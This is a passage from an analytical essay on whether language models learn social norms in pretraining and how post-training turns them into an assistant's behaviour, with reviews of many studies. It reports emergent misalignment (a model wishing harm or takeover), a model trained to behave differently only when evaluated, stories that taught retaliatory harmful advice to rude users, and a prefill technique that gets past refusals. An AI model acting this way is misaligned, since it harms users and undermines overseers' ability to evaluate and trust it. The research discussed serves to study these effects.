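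The sampling method can make a policy look much firmer than the predictions behind it, so the same network, with the same parameters, could look undecided or committed to forum A's norm. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, 62% of the letters are refusals. At 0.5, 73% are, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.6, every letter would be a refusal.

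How consistently a language model answers depends partly on its sampling settings. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) discusses this problem for researchers who infer a model's confidence from that consistency. It suggests sampling in exact proportion to the model's probabilities, arguing that this does not distort them. Anyone looking for norms in a base model needs the same precaution, since a perfectly consistent series of refusals may reflect a sampling setting the developer chose.

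After post-training, a model can describe a mix of views accurately but fail to reproduce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to the model's token probabilities and links it to post-training. Such a model might correctly report that 62% of replies approve, yet write an approving reply nearly every time it is asked for one. An accurate description of a group's views therefore doesn't show how the model will respond when it writes a reply itself.

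### Do the norms belong to the characters?

One influential view treats a language model as a simulator. The pseudonymous writer janus set it out in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave a related account in terms of role play in 2023. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, summarise the simulator view as the claim that a model simulates, more or less faithfully, the processes that produced its training text. On this view, the indignant aunt on forum B has a norm about loans, but the network that produces her lines does not.

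The best argument for the view is that a base model can express different norms when it continues the same text twice. Given only the story of the loan, it may write as the aunt on the first run and as the man who thinks every family loan ends badly on the second. Each will probably stay in character for the rest of the thread, but only the network's ability to produce both carries over between runs. If the aunt's norm belonged to the network, it is hard to see why it would disappear on the second run.

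A critic can reply that the characters' commitments have real consequences, just as an actor who signs a valid cheque on stage has spent money regardless of the script. This is a good reason to care about simulated characters, particularly once a program can send their letters, but it doesn't show that the network shares their norms. The simulator view is about who has the norm, so it is compatible with the aunt's letter committing the brother to a loan.

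A better objection is that real networks simulate characters imperfectly. If all of a network's characters were a little too hard on brothers who refuse, that tendency could not belong to any one character. The bias toward Anglo-American ideas of good conduct that Ramezani and Xu found in models' judgements of foreign manners might be such a tendency, although it was much weaker in one of their base models than in the post-trained version. Still, a shared bias may only be an error, just as many world maps show Greenland far too large even though their makers don't favour it.

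The simulator view also explains why it is hard to ask what a base model does "as itself". According to the persona selection model, post-training makes one of the characters the default. Before post-training, the network produces a likely character if nobody names one.

### Are people pattern completers too?

The simulator view contrasts a network that continues patterns with a person who really holds a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reduce that contrast by modelling people as pattern completers. They suppose that a person's brain contains something like a language model, which takes a sequence of earlier states, treated as symbols, and samples a likely next one. They call this predictive pattern completion.

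Leibo and colleagues define the other parts of the theory in terms of what groups do:

- A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a ban.
- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent.
- A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, across a large group of strangers.

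By this definition, lending is a norm on forum B if its members conventionally praise lenders or scold those who refuse, whether or not lending is common.

The theory divides norms into explicit ones, which people can state as rules, and implicit ones, which no community can state in a single agreed wording. Laws and proverbs are explicit, while the norm for how far to stand from someone in conversation is implicit. People may not know why they follow or enforce an implicit norm.

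If decisions work by pattern completion, explicit and implicit norms would have to influence them in different ways. An explicit norm can enter the sequence as words. When the brother remembers his mother saying "family comes first", "of course I'll lend it to you" becomes a more likely continuation. An implicit norm can't enter this way because nobody can state it, so it has to act through the connections that complete the pattern, which earlier experience has shaped. For example, he steps back when he is standing too close, without recalling a rule. A language model has counterparts to both, since a developer can write a rule into its context, and pretraining leaves other regularities in its parameters.

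The theory's main contribution here is to answer the easy objection that a network follows no norms because it only continues patterns. A man who lends because lending comes to mind as the obvious thing to do may well be following a norm, so continuing patterns doesn't rule out following one. But an actor improvising a character could use the same mechanism to voice norms that don't guide him. Finding pattern completion in a network therefore would not settle whether the network is guided by a norm or only voicing it.

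Leibo and colleagues also follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in judging a theory by its usefulness, and do not claim to have found out how people really work. Even if people and networks perform the same operation, their histories differ. A child learns about sharing partly from other people's disapproval of what the child does, whereas a network learns from text about disapproval directed at others. The pretraining loss penalises a network for failing to predict a scolding, but never for behaviour that would deserve one. A child's learning also takes place within a single life, while a network learns to continue text by millions of writers.

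Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. In 2016 AI safety researchers considered this a hard problem because the designer would have to specify every such constraint. Leibo and colleagues point out that a system built on a language model can now simply be told to behave as a human janitor would. They say that when such systems fail, the failure looks more like forgetting which role they are meant to play. This is an encouraging sign of how much the network has learned, but it also suggests that the system follows the janitor's norms only while it is playing the janitor.

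### Predictions that change the world

Active inference, a theory in neuroscience and cognitive science, suggests another way prediction could lead to norms. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by changing the world to fit it. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold or put on a jumper. Active inference theorists often model a preference as a prediction that the organism acts to make true. A norm could work similarly. If a brother firmly expects to be someone who helps his sister, he can make that prediction true by lending her the money.

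Pretraining trains a network only to revise its predictions. The corpus is fixed, so the network's predictions don't change the text that follows, and the network can't lower its loss by making that text easier to predict.

Once a model is deployed, its outputs affect the world. Kulveit and colleagues note that people publish generated text on web pages, carry out plans that a model wrote, feed its output into other software, and pick up ideas from it. They describe every token in a conversation with a user as a "micro-action". They think the main thing a language model lacks is a tight loop from its actions back to its perceptions. When they wrote in 2023, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and the effects of one model's outputs mostly did not reach the next one's training. A model that searches the web and reads the results has a short loop within its context,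 but that loop doesn't change its parameters.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Pezzulo and colleagues, who see a deeper difference between living things and language models. In their view, living things learn by acting on their surroundings for a purpose, which gives them a sense that some things matter, and their later knowledge rests on that sense. Kulveit and colleagues think that faster feedback could remove most of this difference. But their own description of the training data shows how far a base model is from having a point of view. They compare the data to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in another year. Someone with no other experience would learn what many people want from their brothers without ever having had a brother.

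They expect models' outputs to feed back into training in three ways, each more direct than the last: models' published text could enter later corpora, developers could train on conversations with users, or a model could keep learning from its own outputs and people's responses. Even the least direct of these could strengthen a norm without any system preferring it. Suppose half the loan replies in the next corpus come from a model set to always pick the most likely verdict. That model would approve every loan, so the share of approving replies would rise from 62% to 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 1 = 81%, and the next base model would learn to predict approval 81% of the time.

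Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder prediction that closing the loop would lead models to make the world match their predictions more closely. Their paper reports no experiment testing this. Even if they are right, such a model would have a drive toward predictability rather than either forum's norm. A model that predicted brothers would refuse could reduce its error by encouraging them to refuse, whether or not anyone thought they should.

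### Being answerable to others

David Schlangen, a computational linguist, thinks training on prediction alone lacks a community that can demand reasons. His paper *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) is about the norms of using words correctly, not moral norms, but its distinction between norm conformance and norm participation applies to both. A system shows norm conformance if it behaves as the norm requires, and norm participation if it treats the norm as a reason that it can offer, ask for and dispute.

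He starts with someone who glimpses a large tabby cat and says "There is a tiger." An image-captioning model might make the same mistake, because it has learned to produce certain words in response to certain visual features. For a human speaker, the rule is that one *ought* to say "tiger" when there is a tiger and one wants to report it in English. Other people can therefore challenge the speaker by denying that the rule applies, because the animal is a cat, or by questioning the rule's authority, as in "Says who?"

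Schlangen argues that such challenges are a central part of language. He cites a study in which about half of very young children's attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair, where the speakers sort out a misunderstanding. He also cites an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court decided whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. Tomatoes are fruits in botany but vegetables in ordinary usage, and counting past uses of the words could not have settled which classification should apply.

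He considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would need no correction, so its conformance would be indistinguishable from participation. He replies that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms and that the training data contain it. There probably isn't one for a word like "weed", and there isn't one for the loan either. Forum A and forum B disagree, so a network can't become accurate enough to make the question "Says who?" unnecessary.

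The reply is harder to apply to a large text predictor than it was to the captioning systems of 2022, because the predictor's corpus also contains people's challenges and excuses. If someone asks the simulated aunt why refusing was selfish, a good predictor can produce the reasons such a person would give, and it can have her withdraw the charge when she learns that the brother was broke. Fluent answers to a challenge therefore can't show that a system participates in a norm. A base model's parameters also don't change when a user objects, so the correction lasts only as long as the context, and the same accusation may return in the next thread.

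Schlangen's other requirement, which is harder to imitate, is that someone who makes a claim takes on commitments and may suffer if those commitments turn out to be unwarranted. In his view, a system can't suffer the consequences, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility for the commitments the system appears to make. This is a sensible rule about responsibility, but requiring the ability to suffer consequences sets a high standard for having a norm. A hermit can hold himself to a rule with nobody to punish him, although he may have needed other people to learn it.

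On the scale from encoding a norm to endorsing it, the participation view describes endorsement. It gives good reason to doubt that a base model endorses anything, but someone who conforms out of habit, without ever giving or accepting a reason, can still be guided by a norm. So the view doesn't rule out that pretraining produces norms that guide what a model does.

### Base models as describers of people

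If base models mostly learn what people do, they should predict people's choices well, including the choices that nobody recommends. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by comparing 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models, from 23 families, had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game:

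- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round (1,788 decisions).
- In persuasion, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale (3,180 decisions).
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers and could walk away (1,182 decisions).
- In ten-round matrix games, players faced either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about coordinating on one of two options (3,900 decisions).

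The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far. They recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. Then they correlated these probabilities with the people's decisions. They left out a comparison between two models if either put less than 80% of its probability on the possible decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This left 235 comparisons.

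| Setting | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models still won five times as often in repeated games when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and the ratio was similar when both received the chat format, so the prompt format does not explain their lead. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, so the post-trained models did not lose simply because they misunderstood the task. Pairs from the same family are not independent, and Qwen alone supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, but base models won most comparisons in each of the seven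 largest families.

In the last two settings, one-shot games and lotteries, people made single decisions. The games came from a set of 2,416 with about 93,000 human choices, and the lotteries were 1,001 choices between two gambles. Post-trained models won most of these comparisons. They also led in the first round of bargaining, 61 to 32, when there was no history yet, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Their first-round leads in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) were small enough to be due to chance.

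Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias. Post-trained models predict that people will behave as they should, which makes the predictions more accurate when people do so but less accurate when they bluff or retaliate. General damage to the models' abilities is unlikely to explain the errors, because the post-trained models did better on single decisions.

However, "normative" in this argument covers both what human raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at .41 on average, compared with .28 for base models. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which raters would be unlikely to call cooperative.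 A model can therefore move closer to what game theory prescribes without necessarily moving closer to any group's norm.

The result supports the idea that prediction gives base models good descriptions of how people respond to one another. It does not show that base models lack norms, just as a card player who is excellent at predicting when others will cheat can still have strict principles. Shapira and colleagues measured models' predictions about people and did not let the models play, so their experiment cannot show how a base model would play.

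A correlation also misses some biases. If a model overestimated every person's chance of accepting a fair offer by 20 percentage points, its correlation with people's decisions would not change. A base model could therefore score higher in these comparisons and still predict that people will behave uniformly better than they do.

### Does prediction contain an ideal?

Some experiments suggest a bias of this kind. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of various things, such as hours of television a day. In a separate prompt, they asked for the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 quantities, that number was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

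This first result is weak, because GPT-4 gave a number near 3 for most of the quantities. Its spontaneous answers averaged 3.7 for calories eaten per day, 3.1 for minutes late to an appointment and 3.6 for phone checks per day. The ideal was usually lower than the average, and often zero, so almost any small number counted as a move toward the ideal.

The later version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), asked plainer questions about 500 concepts, such as how many hours of TV a person watches in a day. After removing failed prompts and concepts whose average and ideal were the same, the researchers had 444 answers from GPT-4. Of these, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with about half expected by chance.

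The researchers also tested base models. Sivaprasad and colleagues report these shares of answers on the ideal side:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The results were statistically significant for four of the five base models, all but the smallest. The pull toward the ideal was stronger in every post-trained version and tended to grow with model size. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that this pull seems to come from pretraining and that post-training strengthens it. But they also say its origin remains under-explored, and their summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the source of the ideals as an open question.

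The pull toward the ideal may come from the training text. The researchers compared each model's answer with the average that the same model reported, not with a measured average. People who write about "the average" often quote a statistic, while people who answer a plain question may give a flattering figure or slip into advice. A perfect predictor would reproduce both habits, so its answer to the plain question would be closer to the ideal than the average it reported. Psychologists have also found that what comes to people's minds is a mixture of what is common and what is good, so the text people write may already contain the pull. However, when Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the size of the pull across concepts, they found no correlation between models and people (−.02), which counts against simple copying.

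One experiment used an invented hobby, "glubbing," to control what information GPT-4 had about it. The prompt listed 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one version, the prompt also described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to longer hours. In another, shorter hours got the better grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave one shifted toward the better grades. The value assigned to the hours therefore affected the output even though the prompt supplied their frequencies. But GPT-4 is post-trained, and the prompt also supplied the ideal, so the experiment does not show that pretraining alone gives a model an ideal of its own.

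An ideal amount also differs from a norm. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate how many weeks a patient would need to recover, its answer was on the ideal side of its own average for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms. The ideal was usually a shorter recovery. Sending patients home too early on this basis would be dangerous, but it would be wishful thinking rather than following a norm, since no group criticises people for recovering slowly. To count as evidence of an action-guiding norm, the pull toward an ideal would have to affect what the model does where a standard of conduct applies, such as whether its letters promise the sister her money more often than the letters in its training text do.

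Pretraining leaves differences in values that carry over into later systems. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which predict people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback and start from a pretrained language model. Their scores partly reflected the values of the model they started from, although enough preference data could narrow the differences. The starting model may have had leanings of its own, or its corpus may just have contained a different mix of views. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training small base models on artificial forums, varying how strongly members praise lending while keeping the share who lend fixed. If models trained on stronger praise more often promised loans in the letters they wrote, prediction would have produced more than a description of what people do.

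## How does later training turn a described norm into one the assistant follows?

Later training can make the Assistant follow a described norm by changing the character the network produces when it writes the Assistant's replies. A base model can already continue a thread as the aunt from forum B would. If a developer then trains it on dialogues in which the Assistant gives the aunt's advice, the network only has to learn to give the Assistant a norm it could already write for another character.

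Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this account in *The Persona Selection Model* at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They hold that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new, and it builds on the simulator view of base models. They mainly add an explanation of how training on one kind of example affects the Assistant's behaviour elsewhere.

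### What an example implies about the speaker

A post-training example consists of a user's message and the reply the developer wants. Marks and colleagues predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

In the strictest version of this idea, each training example shifts the odds between the characters the Assistant might be, as examples in the context do, but the change stays in the network's parameters. Suppose there are only two candidates, one with forum A's norm (60% likely) and one with forum B's (40% likely). As before, the first condemns a refusal 10% of the time and the second 80%.

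| Training examples | How much likelier from the character with B's norm | Chance that the Assistant has B's norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Asked about forum B, it replies "They would tell you to lend" | Equally likely | 40% |
| Asked for advice, it replies "You were wrong to refuse" | 8 times | 84% |
| Two replies of the second kind | 64 times | 98% |

Both characters know what forum B's members think, so accurate reports about the forum don't help to tell the two characters apart, no matter how many a developer adds. The same verdict becomes evidence about the speaker when "forum B says" is changed to "I say".

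In real training, a single example changes the network's parameters only slightly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. There are also more than two candidates. A flatterer, for example, would condemn the refusal too if the user clearly felt guilty about it. A developer who wants the Assistant to have forum B's norm therefore also needs examples in which the user hopes to hear that he did nothing wrong.

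The account also predicts that norms will spread beyond the cases in the training data, because the network has learned which traits go together in people. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer wants the Assistant to keep its standing instructions confidential. Training it to reply "I don't know" when users ask about them would keep them secret, but the reply is false, so the account predicts that the Assistant would become more willing to lie in general. Training it to reply "I can't say" would keep them secret without that side effect.

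### Small changes with wide effects

Several experiments fit these predictions. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, so a description alone had changed its behaviour.

This is only a first step towards a norm of the Assistant's own, because the prompt named Pangolin, much as a user can ask for the reply of a forum B regular, and because answering in German is a habit that nobody enforces. An experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025) is closer to the default case, because the training documents described the model under its own name, Llama Nemotron. According to these documents, it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. After training,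 the model added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

In other experiments, training models on a narrow behaviour also changed unrelated behaviours. After training on archaic bird names, one model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so on the persona account, the training made the network treat the Assistant as a person of that time.

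Emergent misalignment is the best-known case. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious and less likely to be a decent, competent assistant. The flawed code was therefore evidence of a character who would recommend harming people, even though no training example did so.

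It is easy in hindsight to invent a character who fits any result, so a variation on the experiment is more informative. Training on the same code no longer produces broad misconduct when the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising the child for real bullying teaches bullying.

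If every training message asks for insecure code, the network can learn to write it on request without needing to change anything else. This explains the result more simply than the persona account, but unlike that account, it doesn't explain why training without the request affected conversations unrelated to code.

Evidence from inside the network also supports the persona account. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned. They found an activation pattern they called the "toxic persona" feature and could increase or reduce the misconduct by steering the model with it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so at least some of the misconduct seems to draw on what the network had learned about such characters.

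### Stories about other people

If the Assistant's behavior depends on evidence about the Assistant, training on stories about humans should have little effect on it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short, artificial stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the rest, both people are polite and the advice is good.

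Another model then played a user in ordinary conversations about new problems, such as a medical question or a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The Assistant had learned something like a rule of retaliation from the people it wrote about in the stories.

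A second experiment used preferences that the characters never stated. The researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 stories in which helpers advised others on spreadsheets or comforted them after a loss. The helpers always said useful things, and their feelings showed only through hints in the narration, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. When the researchers later offered the Assistant a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 43% if the narration had been neutral, and 16% if the helpers had seemed to dislike spreadsheets.

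The Assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. In one set of stories, kind helpers started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive helpers talked about crows. When the trained Assistant was told not to do something, it talked about bees about 50% of the time and crows about 10%. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it talked about crows more than bees, so the network had learned both habits.

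In one experiment, characters in 6,000 stories argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today, and small details such as a Yale sweatshirt linked them to elite or less prestigious universities. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the elite characters argued for protecting future generations, and 27.5% of the time when the researchers assigned the universities at random. The researchers infer that the network represents the Assistant as more like people from elite universities.

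The second measure in that experiment is less clear. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused one of two fictional charities 16.3% of the time. After training on stories with randomly assigned universities, it chose that charity 69.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% when the elite characters defended the future and 44.8% when they defended the present. Which characters held which view affected the choices, but training on both sides of the debate affected them more.

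*Story Imprinting* points out that these findings complicate the persona account. A story about two humans doesn't state what the Assistant is like, and it is hard to imagine a familiar character from the pretraining corpus who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The paper suggests that the network matches situations instead. Its internal state after a user's insult resembles its state after an insult in a story, so it continues in the same way. A defender of the persona account could reply that a story about how helpful people behave is indirect evidence about any helpful character, including the Assistant.

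On either explanation, a description of someone following a norm can affect what the Assistant does if that person is enough like the Assistant. If the corpus shows forum B's members as patient, knowledgeable advisers and forum A's as sneering, the Assistant may adopt more of forum B's norms even if forum A supplies more of the text. The effect could be weaker in real training, where a few stories would be a small share of the text. When the researchers trained a base model on the stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text, the traits transferred much less.

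### What pretraining supplies

The persona account implies that a model already represents the traits that make up the Assistant before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The researchers had 17 of these copies write about a character called Alex who either had or lacked a given trait. The difference in average activations between the two cases gave a direction for each of four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour.

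Steering the finished assistant with some directions taken after only 0.22% of pretraining still made its replies express the trait more strongly. These early directions differed greatly from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and humour barely emerged. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens existing traits rather than creating them.

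The experiment shows that the finished assistant still responds to these directions, but not that post-training used them to shape the Assistant. In Apertus 8B, a second model, most of the early directions for evil had almost no effect after post-training. The four traits also aren't norms. A direction for impoliteness might make any character ruder, but it doesn't determine whether turning down a sister's request counts as rude.

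In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put a norm-following persona into the pretraining corpus. They selected about 10% of the documents, with half of the selected text harmful and half harmless. They inserted a short first-person comment into each one, assessing the preceding text against a written constitution. A special marker indicated the change of speaker, and post-training used the same marker for the Assistant's replies. The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage and some never, but all received the same post-training.

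The models then chose between two options in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. Models that had seen the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than untreated models and 19 points less often than models that saw the comments only late. The first group ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a fifth of the text, the advantages were only about 2 and 4 points.

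In another test at the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues wrote the comments in the third person. The resulting model scored close to an untreated one on following the constitution, though it was slightly better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers. Similar moral content had much less effect when it wasn't in the voice that later became the Assistant's. This is the closest experimental parallel to the difference between "forum B says" and "I say".

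That seems to conflict with the story experiments, in which third-person narration changed the Assistant a lot. But those stories also contained dialogue and showed a character who, like the Assistant, gave advice to someone who had asked for it. They were all the data in a short, late training run, while the comments added only about 0.55% to a long one. Grammatical person may therefore matter less than whether the network treats the speaker and the Assistant as similar.

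The first-person comments, too, helped in the dilemmas only when the post-training replies came from a similar persona. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding. To test whether what a model learned in pretraining carried over, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model trained on the comments throughout pretraining still cited that article at 21% of its normal rate, on average over five articles, while a model trained without them never did. Neither result shows that the models would follow the constitution in practice, because a model can cite a rule without following it, and the dilemmas measured only the probabilities of two written options.

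Minder and colleagues found that values were more robust when training on them started early. They conclude that post-training can't install values the model did not learn in pretraining, but this is a stronger claim than their experiments support, because they tested small models and one type of post-training. By contrast, the story experiments changed the stated moral priorities of GPT-4.1, a much larger, finished model, by training it on 6,000 texts, although its pretraining data presumably included both positions.

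### Where the Assistant departs from a community

The character a model has after post-training need not share the norms of any community in the corpus. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the members of r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe problems with their partners and readers vote on the replies. The forum has a strong norm of telling people to leave controlling or abusive partners. Van Nuenen gave the models 11,565 posts without mentioning the forum and compared each answer with the highest-voted substantial comment.

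In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling and tells her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano describes a "challenging dynamic" and suggests an open conversation and couples counselling. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have recognised much of the same harm. Even on 891 posts that all four models classified as harmful, their advice favoured leaving much less than the forum's did. The researcher calls this recognition without authorization, because the models acknowledge the harm but rarely tell the person to act on it.

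His leave ratio measures how strongly the wording favours leaving over staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. He also calculated it for 153 posts on which at least 70% of the longer, well-rated comments favoured leaving.

| Source of advice | All posts | The 153 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
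| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

van Nuenen stresses that the gap is widest where the forum is most certain, and concludes that the models hold back however clear the case is. The figures suggest something slightly different. He selected the 153 posts for their human comments, which guarantees a high human score. The models' ratios also rose on these posts, by between 40% and 70%, while the top comments' ratio rose by 50%. So the models did respond to the seriousness of a case, but from a lower starting point.

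When he told the models to respond like a forum commenter, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. They could therefore express more of the forum's norm than they did by default. But they also comforted the person more and gave permission to act less, so they imitated the forum poorly in the respect that matters most to it.

A cautious answer can still follow a norm. A counsellor who avoids telling clients what to do is following a professional standard, and the Assistant may be expressing a similar one. The forum isn't always right, since its advice assumes that the person can afford to leave.

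The Assistant's vocabulary differs as well. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted "must", "should", "have to" and similar expressions in text by people and by AI systems. In a preprint that has not yet been through peer review, they report these rates per 10,000 words:

| Kind of text | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short narratives from news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
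| Fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

The gap varied by expression. Averaged over the narratives and the answers, people used "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and AI systems used it 1.7 times, but AI systems used "must" slightly more often than people (3.4 times against 2.5). Hart and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the formal prose that dominates their training text, in which "you have to help her" is less common than in everyday speech. They found only partial support for this. If it fully explained the gap, models should come closest to human rates for expressions that have become more common in books since 1960, but the seven positive expressions showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction.

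Fewer words of obligation don't imply weaker norms. "Lend her the money" contains none, and neither does a letter promising the loan. "I had to sell the car" contains one but expresses no norm. The counts describe how the Assistant expresses obligation, which affects how strict it sounds, but they don't show what it would do.

Both studies compared finished assistants with people, so neither shows that post-training caused the difference. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is a plausible cause but says his design can't isolate it, while Hart and colleagues point to the pretraining text. Comparing each assistant with its own base model, as Shapira and colleagues did for games, would help separate the two explanations.

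### Do the norms give way under pressure?

In a rival account, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that post-training instils shallow dispositions, which give way when norms conflict. Suppose the brother asks the Assistant for a letter that humiliates his sister for asking him for money. The Assistant has learned to do what users ask and also to avoid cruelty. Someone who held both norms would notice the conflict and have some way of deciding between them. If the Assistant has only two separate habits, the result may depend on which habit the wording of the request triggers more strongly.

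Some evidence fits this account. Marks and colleagues mention that people can often get a harmful answer by writing its first words themselves, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because the model then tends to carry on. They explain that the network is still simulating the Assistant, since a character who has started to comply will probably continue. Even so, if half a sentence can override a norm, that norm guides the Assistant only in a narrow range of situations.

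Minder and colleagues found that refusals were especially fragile. After they trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The models' choices in moral dilemmas also got worse after the chemistry training, but the models that had seen the constitution's comments from the start still did better than the others, even when the researchers removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals. A model's refusals may therefore be shallower than its other moral choices, and how shallow they are may depend on when the training took place.

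These tests changed the networks or their training, so they provide only indirect evidence about conflicts between norms. The two accounts are also compatible, because the persona account explains where the Assistant's dispositions come from, and a character can have shallow commitments that give way when tested.

### The network's norm or the Assistant's?

Even if the Assistant follows forum B's norm, the network that produces it might have a different norm or none. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about this. At one extreme, the network is like an actor with its own goals, who plays the Assistant only as long as that suits those goals. At the other, it is like a simulation engine, with no stake in what the Assistant does.

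They are unsure which view is closest to the truth, and their observations support different views. Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant with extensive post-training, received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format. It continued with lines of computer code, as though the sentence came from a data file. It did not write the poem, as one would expect if the norm of doing what people ask belonged to the Assistant and not to the network.

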